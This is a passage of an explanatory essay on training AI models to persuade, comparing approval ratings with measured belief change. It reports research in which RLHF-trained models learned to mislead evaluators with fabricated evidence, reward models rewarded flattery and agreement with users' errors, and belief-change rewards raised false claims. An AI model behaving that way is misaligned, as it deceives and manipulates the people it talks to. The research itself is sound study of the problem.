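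Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for dangers it was still learning to assess. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

The risk has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and loss of control. In it, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch people who use a model for an influence campaign, but OpenAI would learn how persuasive the model is only after the public had access to it.

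In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of cyber risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still listed biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities as the tracked categories.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It defines the danger as a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Developers can't determine whether a model has this ability from evaluators' 1-to-5 ratings of arguments.

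## Chatbots trained on approval: length, confidence and polish

OpenAI's evaluators graded models that had already finished training. To see what persuasiveness ratings do as a training signal, researchers would have to train one model on ratings and another on measured belief change, then compare how much each changes people's beliefs. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* fine-tuned a model on persuasive text and measured attitudes, but did not train on ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on belief change, and *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a model for shifting the agreement of another language model that plays the person being persuaded.

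The closest study is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge can't read. Each debater writes several candidate arguments and uses the one that another model rates most persuasive. This is best-of-n selection by rated persuasiveness, with the judge's decision as the outcome, but the ratings come from a model rather than a person. Gains were largest when the same model served as rater and judge. Ratings may therefore work best when they come from the one who has to be persuaded, rather than from a crowdworker grading arguments meant for somebody else.

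The best evidence on optimising for human ratings comes from ordinary chatbots. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores each reply by predicting how people would judge it.

### What chatbot raters judge

On the website Chatbot Arena, a common source of human preference data, users type their own prompts and choose the better of two models' replies. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told raters to score the quality of replies from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they felt were important. Neither group had to say whether a reply was persuasive or had changed their minds.

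Most of the prompts ask for help, not for an argument. Someone who wants a recipe for sloe gin has no opinion for the reply to change, and may have good reason to want a longer answer. The size of a bias measured on such prompts may therefore not apply to persuasion. But the bias would probably arise in the same way, because raters of arguments are also in a hurry and find tone and layout easier to judge than facts, and developers would use the same training methods.

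### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and machine-made preferences for helpful conversation. Training lengthened the average answer to a general question from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When the researchers compared replies of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversation and 53% for technical answers.

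Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for general questions. A reply of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1, and longer replies score below 1. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's replies to those of the model before preference training.

| | Trained on the reward model | Trained on the length formula | Longest of eight untrained replies |
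|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges were language models imitating human annotators. Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length, but length alone can't explain the results. On general questions, the longest of eight replies averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on the formula averaged only 118 and won. The researchers suspect that a training penalty, which kept the model close to its original way of writing, stopped it from padding its replies with repetition, so it had to reach the target length by describing things more fully. Rewarding length can evidently add some useful content, and longer arguments in the debate collections may also contain more of it.

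People's preference for long replies looks fairly mild. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate that preferring the longer reply matches 57% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. Under the conversion used for health campaigns, that is a correlation of about 0.22, far below the 0.73 for crowd judgements of debate arguments. The scores from Singhal and colleagues' reward model for general questions had a much higher correlation with length, at 0.72. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but Singhal and colleagues also found that long replies were only slightly overrepresented among the preferred ones in their training data. They concluded that the reward models were the main source of the problem.

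Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward long answers, and some have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer, both about 180 words long, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing between the two short answers, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models were worse at recognising the correct answer when it was padded, so the short wrong answer could score higher.

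The newer models don't favour brevity everywhere. On a broad benchmark, the older model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length, and those of one of the newest still had a correlation of 0.27. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper by DatologyAI, cites an estimate that the average output of chatbots that don't reason step by step grows about 2.2 times a year, and that of reasoning models about five times. Raters can't be the whole cause, since reasoning models produce long outputs partly because the extra length helps them get more answers right. As of 2026, whether a reward model built on ratings favours length depends on the prompts and on what its makers did to correct it.

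### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several language models hidden instructions. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the replies for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each reply was. The researchers also checked 300 replies themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true number of errors.

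Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive replies and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious replies than in replies written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' checks are a slightly imperfect standard, since the researchers knew what they were hoping to find, and they concede that these ratings are not strictly unbiased.

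Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. The cause is less clear, because an answer's quality may itself make it sound assertive. Refusals may also explain some of the correlation. The cautious instruction raised the share of replies in which the model refused to answer from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier part of the study, refusing lowered quality scores more than any other fault.

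Reward models similarly give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left the rest unchanged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged.

Reward models that penalize hedging are the clearest reason to expect that training on approval would produce a different persuader from training on belief change. In Hagmann and Loewenstein's experiment, readers with strong views changed their beliefs more when the writer admitted doubt, and such a reward model would teach a chatbot to leave that admission out. But raters might well tolerate a writer who grants that others may see an abortion statistic differently, because that is courteous, whereas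 saying "I'm not entirely sure" before a sum suggests that the speaker can't do it.

It is also uncertain how much confidence preference training adds in practice. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies earned the same quality scores. Those models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a recent reward model and saw no increase in its stated confidence, which averaged 81% before training and 80% after. Their training run was short, though, and the percentage a model states is a different measure from how assertive it sounds.

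### Structure, jargon and flattery

Features such as length and technical language tend to occur together, so a correlation with ratings can't show which of them raters like. To separate them, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate one feature, for instance by turning prose into a numbered list, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions, rather than using the original, so that any quirks of the rewriting model would be in both. They made such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

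The four reward models tested chose the list 89.5% of the time and the padded reply 60.1% of the time. People chose lists about as often as the reward models did, but they were less likely to choose replies with jargon or vague language. On those two features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, the amount of the feature in a reply had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

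Jargon shows how this can happen. In a sample of the preference data behind these reward models, when only one of two replies contained jargon, people had picked it 54.4% of the time. Some of those replies presumably contained technical terms because they had more substance. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon without substance, people's preference for it weakened, but the reward models still gave it high scores. The models had learned to reward jargon itself rather than the expertise it can accompany. Jargon had become an exploitable feature, in the sense used earlier, though the raters were not much at fault.

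To test flattery, the researchers used prompts that express an opinion, such as a question implying that modern art is lazy, and compared a neutral reply with a gushing one. People chose the gushing reply about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. General-purpose language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. This is a concern for anyone who replaces human raters with such a judge, as the Zurich researchers did when they picked drafts for ChangeMyView.

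The human figure may be too low, because these people were reading flattery addressed to someone else. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Reward models also favor agreement. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

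For persuasion, a preference for agreement is a more basic problem than a preference for length, because a persuader has to tell people something they don't yet believe. A model that learned from approval to endorse whatever users already think would score well but wouldn't change their beliefs, except perhaps by strengthening them.

### When approval and belief rise together

The evidence so far suggests that optimising for approval would produce long-winded or overconfident text that is less persuasive than its ratings suggest, but one experiment points the other way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences in one version and on people's verdicts on similar arguments in another.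 They also trained a second model to write programs. They had too few human verdicts for that task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, much as hurried evaluators might.

Evaluators then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after this training. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they earned more for being right.

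| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the reward based on verdicts about arguments, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the questions about passages, so they would have done better by guessing. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

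Approval here is a belief, because an evaluator who says, with money at stake, that answer B is correct has been persuaded of B. Wen and colleagues counted accepted errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two possible answers, so the model must have defended the same wrong answer both times. The two figures in each of the first two rows therefore show how persuasive the model's arguments for the same false claims were before and after training. The arguments written after training on Chatbot Arena preferences persuaded evaluators to accept the false claim in another 23.5% of verdicts.

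Training on general approval made a model substantially more persuasive, partly through methods any persuader might use. The trained model stuck to one answer, while the untrained one sometimes began by defending A and finished by defending B. The trained model also fabricated more convincing evidence. After reading one made-up passage of economic statistics, an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer to be correct. Readers in Anthropic's study responded similarly to arguments with invented sources, though the label in that study was belief change.

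These results show that both signals can reward a convincing fabrication, which makes it hard to treat ratings as a measure of style and belief change as a measure of substance. The two signals may agree only in cases like this one, where evaluators came to an unfamiliar passage with no stake in the answer, so whatever made an argument look right also made them believe it. Someone with a settled view on immigration can admire an argument without changing their mind. Wen and colleagues also had no group that judged the questions without seeing an argument, so their figures measure the increase in the model's persuasiveness but not its absolute level.

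### Repairs

The obvious remedy is to remove from the score whatever feature raters or reward models overvalue. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of doing this for length. Penalizing long replies made training fail on two of their three datasets. Other methods cut the average answer to a general question from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, and in the better cases judges rated the answers almost as highly, but replies were still longer than before training. Balancing the training data so that long replies won no more often than short ones removed the correlation between reward and length for general questions. It also cut the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which means the model had been relying mostly on length.

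Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of replies from the training data in which neither reply had a given feature, added the feature to the reply that people had rejected, and trained their reward models to score the altered reply lower. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery. The models had favored those two features no more than people did before this training, which pushed them below the human level.

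Fein and colleagues worked on the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. They averaged the activations for long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and so obtained a direction p that stands for length. For any new reply with activations h, they removed the part that lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older reward model. A similar correction reduced the penalty on hedged answers. It didn't work for flattery. Every version that made the reward models less likely to endorse a user's mistakes had some other drawback, such as making them less likely to endorse a user's correct answers.

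Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another. Suppose the model's score is the sum of three unrelated parts, with length accounting for 50% of the variation, confidence for 20% and useful content for 30%. By the selection formula, choosing the highest-scoring of twelve replies raises confidence by 0.73 standard deviations. If a developer removes the length part, confidence accounts for 40% of the remaining variation, and the same choice raises it by 1.03. The gain in useful content also increases, from 0.89 to 1.26, so whether the change is worth making depends on how much harm the extra confidence does.

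Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They produced an example by training a three-billion-parameter model with a length penalty that took up to 8 points off the reward for every 100 tokens. They then asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer.

| Points deducted per 100 tokens | Average reply | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
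|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% |

With the largest penalty, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 43 points, compared with 24 without one. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so the penalty had not made the model worse in general. The researchers' explanation is that the model cuts hedges first because they take up words and reward models score them lower anyway. This is plausible, but they didn't check whether the trained model hedged less. The rise in confidence is small, and the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain (the 95% interval for the last figure is 29% to 52%). They tested one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

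They also found that a correction for length can appear to work but fail in use. One published method subtracts from each reply's score the amount its length would predict. Across all replies to a set of prompts, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter replies higher, and in three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than before the correction. Health researchers made a similar mistake when they used correlations across people to justify choosing between messages.

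Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can reliably distinguish a real repair from a substitution, because the outcome also depends on the model the developer then trains. They advise training or selecting with the repaired reward model, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting replies, along with whatever the developer wanted, which for a persuasive model would be belief change. Of the 30 published repairs they surveyed, none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution, and none of the researchers had checked what happened to confidence after training.

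## A reward model trained to predict belief change

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on belief change instead of approval, and used it to choose what a chatbot said in political conversations. They did not train a model on ratings, so we cannot use the study to compare the two signals directly, but it shows what selecting for belief change produces.

The data for a direct comparison may already exist. Participants also rated their conversations, for instance on how informative they were, so the researchers could train a second reward model on ratings of the same conversations. Only they could do this, because the conversation logs are private. The persuasion strategies that participants found more informative also tended to change beliefs more, so at least one kind of rating is related to belief change, though informativeness is not the same as persuasiveness.

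### How the experiments worked

The three experiments ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants but only 42,357 unique individuals, because some people took part in more than one experiment. Each participant was given one of 707 political statements, such as that the UK should build housing on low-quality green belt land even if this adds to urban sprawl. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then talked to a language model instructed to persuade them to agree with the statement. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants would have earned the same fee for stopping after two turns. Afterwards, they answered the same questions again.

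The control group for the main comparisons also talked to a language model, but about an unrelated topic such as cats, dogs or homework. Both groups chatted with an AI and answered the questions twice, so neither of those things can explain a difference in their later agreement.

The researchers also randomly assigned the persuading model one of eight instructions. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to appeal to the participant's moral values. Another, called "deep canvassing", was to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing.

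### Choosing replies worked better than imitating conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to use the conversation so far to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They then used this model for best-of-n selection at every turn, with 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

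The researchers compared the reward model with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. They tested four versions of each of two open models from Meta, which had 8 billion and 405 billion parameters: one with the reward model, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with both, and one with neither.

Without the reward model or imitation training, the open models shifted people's views by 7.3 points. The reward model added 2.32 points. Imitation added 0.26, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and combining the two methods had no clear extra benefit. For the smaller model, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect from roughly 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Among open models with the same chat training, a tenfold increase in computing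 power added only 1.83 points.

Imitation probably failed because a conversation can get into the training set just because the person was easily persuaded, and the model then copies all of it. The reward model's labels were equally noisy, since each came from a single person, but it learned an average over tens of thousands of them.

The reward model did not have to be very accurate to achieve this. A gain of 2.32 points over seven turns is about a third of a point per reply. If the effects of successive replies add up, the selection formula implies that the reward model's correlation with a reply's true effect, multiplied by the spread of those effects, was about 0.2 points. A correlation of 0.25 would be enough if that spread was 0.8 points. That is the correlation estimated for ratings of health messages. A signal this weak can produce a sizeable gain when a system applies it at every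 turn, even though it looked too weak to be much use for choosing one advert.

Commercial models gained less from the reward model. In the second experiment, it made no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (−0.08 points). In the third, it added 0.80 points to two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The weighted average of the two results is 0.63 points, on top of a baseline effect of 9.8. The researchers think the gain may be smaller because heavily trained models give uniform replies. If the reward model was equally accurate for both kinds of model, the formula implies that the effects of replies in the third experiment varied less than a third as much for commercial models as for open ones.

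Ordinary commercial training made a bigger difference than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this gain to OpenAI's later training because they believe the underlying model was the same size. Chatbot developers commonly train on user approval, so ratings may have contributed to the gain. But OpenAI's methods are not public, and the update could have improved persuasion in many other ways.

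### What the reward model chose

In the open models, choosing replies with the reward model raised the number of fact-checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, which is a lenient threshold. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages. Their claim counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' counts, and their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' scores.

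The reward model lowers accuracy by 2.22 points and also increases the number of claims, and both changes add false claims. Across all the conditions tested, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Starting from those averages, the reward model would raise the number of false claims per conversation from about 0.9 to 1.2, an increase of more than a third.

Among the eight instructions, those that produced more factual claims also tended to have larger effects. The instruction to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest effect, 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, at least when a chatbot used them. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of belief change on average. The correlation between an instruction's average number of claims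 and its average effect was 0.77, although the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information density is a key reason for AI's persuasive power. In a separate analysis of every combination of model, instruction and training, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among commercial models.

But extra claims can explain only a small part of the reward model's gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. In the commercial models of the third experiment, 0.32 extra claims would add 0.10 of the 0.80 points. Unless the added claims were unusually effective, the reward model must also have been selecting for something else.

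The reward model may have favoured replies that answered what the participant had just said, since it read the whole conversation before scoring them. It may also have favoured coherent writing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, suggest that larger models may write more persuasive messages because their writing is more coherent and consistent. Confidence and polish could also have influenced the scores. The analysis of the reward model's choices covered claims and accuracy but not tone or fluency, so the experiments don't show that belief change avoids the biases people suspect in ratings.

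### Claims or length

The researchers measure what they call information density by counting claims per conversation, not per word. A model that writes more will usually make more claims, so the apparent effect of facts could be an effect of length, as with the Wikipedia score for debate arguments. When the researchers compared claims with effects across the eight instructions, they did not adjust for how much the model wrote.

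The instructions were assigned at random, so they caused the differences in persuasion. But an instruction to use facts changes many things about a reply. It may make the reply longer, better organised and less personal, and any of those changes could have contributed to the persuasion.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to separating length from content in *Just the Facts*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had a language model restate it in a sentence, and recorded how confident people were that the statement was true, from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 believers, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation or the measurement at a time.

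| Condition | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Belief-First Rating | Asked for the first rating before people gave their evidence | 10.3 |
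| Abstracted Summary | Left people's evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts condition clearly differed from the baseline. In the Concise condition, the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of effect. Long replies therefore don't seem to be necessary. The result doesn't rule out that dense replies are, because the shorter replies made more claims per 100 words (3.0 instead of 2.1).

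The Concise result also casts doubt on the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Instead, the effect was 2.7 points larger, and the 95% interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.5 points. However, the two teams counted claims differently. The AI made about 12.5 specific empirical claims in the baseline and 7.9 in the Concise condition. If only those claims matter, the expected reduction is 1.4 points, which is just inside the interval.

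Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons with the baseline could reliably detect only large differences, of 6 or 7 points. Their evidence fits a model in which a few relevant facts produce most of the belief change and further ones add little. If that model is right, a developer who rewarded claim count directly would get responses padded with facts.

In the No Facts condition, the AI made 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. It still said that the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. Without facts, a fluent model trying to persuade people changed their beliefs little, which is one of the stronger reasons to think that training on belief change rewards substance. Removing the facts also removed sources, precision and most of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show which of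 these mattered.

Warmth, by contrast, seems to have contributed little. When the researchers told the AI to be brief or just to inform, it cut its rapport-building by more than one standard deviation but kept most of its evidence, and its effect on beliefs did not detectably fall. Across four of the conditions, scoring one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and scoring one higher on sources and experts with a further 3.2-point fall. The associations for rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were close to zero. These are correlations, and another language model did the scoring, but they are consistent with the No Facts result. If raters like reassurance for its own sake, which the ChangeMyView comparison left open, a model trained on their choices would learn to offer reassurance even though it does little to change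 beliefs.

Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. When asked what they found persuasive, those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People whose belief had not changed often complained of too little depth or evidence. These explanations are believable because the No Facts condition supports them. By themselves they would be weak evidence, because people don't always know why they changed their minds, and being persuaded by facts is more flattering than being persuaded by kindness.

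### Whether false claims help

False evidence might persuade people as facts do, and a model can invent an unlimited amount of it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the larger open model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points smaller than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

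They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion and not a cause of it. They also found no sign, in any of the three experiments, that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. An experiment of this size could not detect any plausible effect of half a claim, so the result is little evidence about whether lies persuade.

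The result from Hackenburg and colleagues also conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's experiment, where the prompt that allowed invented facts worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues compared invented facts with an instruction that already produced plenty of facts, whereas none of Anthropic's other three prompts asked the model to include as many facts as possible. The invented facts in Anthropic's experiment may have worked because they were specific, and their falsehood may have made no difference to readers who couldn't detect it.

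That would also explain why accuracy falls even when nobody asks the model to lie. A model that has to make many claims will use up the well-established ones and move on to claims it is less likely to get right. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

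Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Imitating successful conversations raised the open models' accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Most of the conversations in the first experiment involved GPT-4o, so the models may have learned some of its factual accuracy along with its style.

### Answers that please the experimenter

After nine minutes with a chatbot arguing for housing on the green belt, a participant might report a few points more agreement out of politeness to the chatbot or the researchers. Comparing against the control group doesn't remove this effect, because control participants, who talked about cats, don't know which answer would please.

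One check in the conspiracy experiments was to tell people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were trying to please, this should have made the effect larger. The effect was 1.8 points smaller than the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check isn't decisive, because the announcement may also have made people more wary, which could have cancelled out any increase from trying to please.

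The No Facts condition is a better check, although Costello and colleagues did not design it as one. The AI told participants that their theory was false, as it did in the baseline, so they had the same opportunity to be polite. Their belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline. If politeness was equally strong in both conditions, it can account for at most about a third of the baseline effect. That assumption could be wrong, because people may find it easier to give way when they have a respectable reason.

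In the original procedure, people listed their evidence before giving their first rating, and the statement they rated often contained that evidence. Listing the evidence might have affected the first rating, and a lower second rating might have meant only that one piece of evidence was wrong. Two more checks changed how belief was measured, one by moving the first rating earlier and the other by leaving the evidence out of the statement, and neither made a detectable difference. In a second experiment, with a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 after one about something else, so answering the same question twice explains very little of the change.

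Politeness affects training only if some candidate replies elicit more of it than others. A chatbot that ends each turn by asking the participant to concede a point makes it awkward for them to return to their old answer a minute later. A reward model trained on immediate answers could learn to favor such requests, which would inflate measured belief change much as jargon inflates ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis did not test for this.

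### Effects that fade

Participants in the first experiment had two conversations, on different issues. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them the same questions again. The table gives the effects of GPT-4o compared with the control group, in points.

| | Immediately | A month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
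| 200-word message, no conversation | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

Politeness is unlikely to explain the remaining 3 or 4 points, since few people would still be humouring a chatbot after a month. It may explain some of the points that disappeared, and the rest may have been real changes that people forgot or that later news and conversations reversed.

In the researchers' direct comparison, the conversation was 2.94 points more persuasive than the written message immediately afterwards, but almost all of that lead was gone a month later. The follow-up can't rule out a lasting advantage of a point or so, but a trainer who chose the conversation for its larger immediate effect would have used a much longer interaction and perhaps gained nothing that lasted.

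Nobody knows how much of the reward model's 2.32-point gain lasted, because the follow-up covered only the first experiment, which supplied the model's training data. If the gain faded at the same rate as the conversations' overall effect, between 0.8 and 1.0 points would remain. If it faded like the conversation's advantage over the written message, almost nothing would. A reward model trained on immediate answers can't distinguish replies that change beliefs lastingly from replies that change them briefly.

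Training on answers given a month later would fix this, but it would require more readers. If differences between messages shrink to about 40% of their original size, detecting them takes roughly six times as many readers by the sample-size formula, and some of those readers will not come back. Even if an attitude lasts, people may not act on it.

Belief change does not always fade. Costello and colleagues report that it did not weaken substantially over two months in the original experiments on conspiracy theories. This may be because someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave can remember the explanation, whereas agreement with a housing policy depends on weighing many considerations, and a month of other arguments can reverse the change. That explanation is speculative, since the studies also differ in country, participants and the strength of people's initial opinions.

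### Claims that readers cannot check

Politeness and fading both make the measured belief change larger than the change a trainer wants. Unchecked falsehoods are a different problem because the belief change they produce can be real. Whether that counts as gaming the signal depends on the trainer's goal. It would not for a propagandist who only wants to change beliefs. But a health agency wants people to believe true things, so for the agency a false claim that readers accept is an exploitable feature in the strict sense.

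Readers have little chance of catching inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI could be if it combined the most effective model, instruction, training and personal information. The 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had started out opposed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, a participant would see a new claim every 24 seconds while also reading and typing replies.

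People who can't check a claim have to decide whether to trust whoever makes it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%. Most of the effect remained, as it did in the conspiracy experiments among people with little trust in AI, so deference to the machine can't be the main explanation for AI persuasion. But 28% is a large reduction for a short message that didn't change the arguments. It is about the size of the reward model's proportional gain in the open models, and a model rewarded for belief change could try to increase its reward by sounding neutral.

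A developer could use an automatic fact-checker to catch errors that readers can't, subtracting points for each inaccurate claim before choosing the winning reply. If inaccuracy adds nothing to persuasion once the number of claims is accounted for, as Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis suggests, the penalty should reduce persuasion only slightly. The checker agreed well with professionals on ordinary conversations, but once it became part of the training signal, selection would favour replies with false claims it tends to miss, such as a precise figure from a report that nobody can find online.

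## Cheap measurements of belief change: single readers and simulated listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on more than 56,000 conversations, which few developers could afford to collect. Researchers have tried two cheaper ways to get a similar signal. One reuses the few thousand before-and-after answers that Anthropic published, treating each reader's shift as a measure of how persuasive the argument was. The other replaces readers with a simulated listener, a language model that plays the person being persuaded and reports its agreement.

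### Pairs made from single readers

For *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Antony Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small open model in three stages. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, then fine-tuned it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's collection, and finally applied preference optimization to pairs of arguments from that collection. Each pair contained two arguments for the same claim whose readers' shifts in belief differed by more than two points on a seven-point scale. They marked the argument with the larger shift as preferred.

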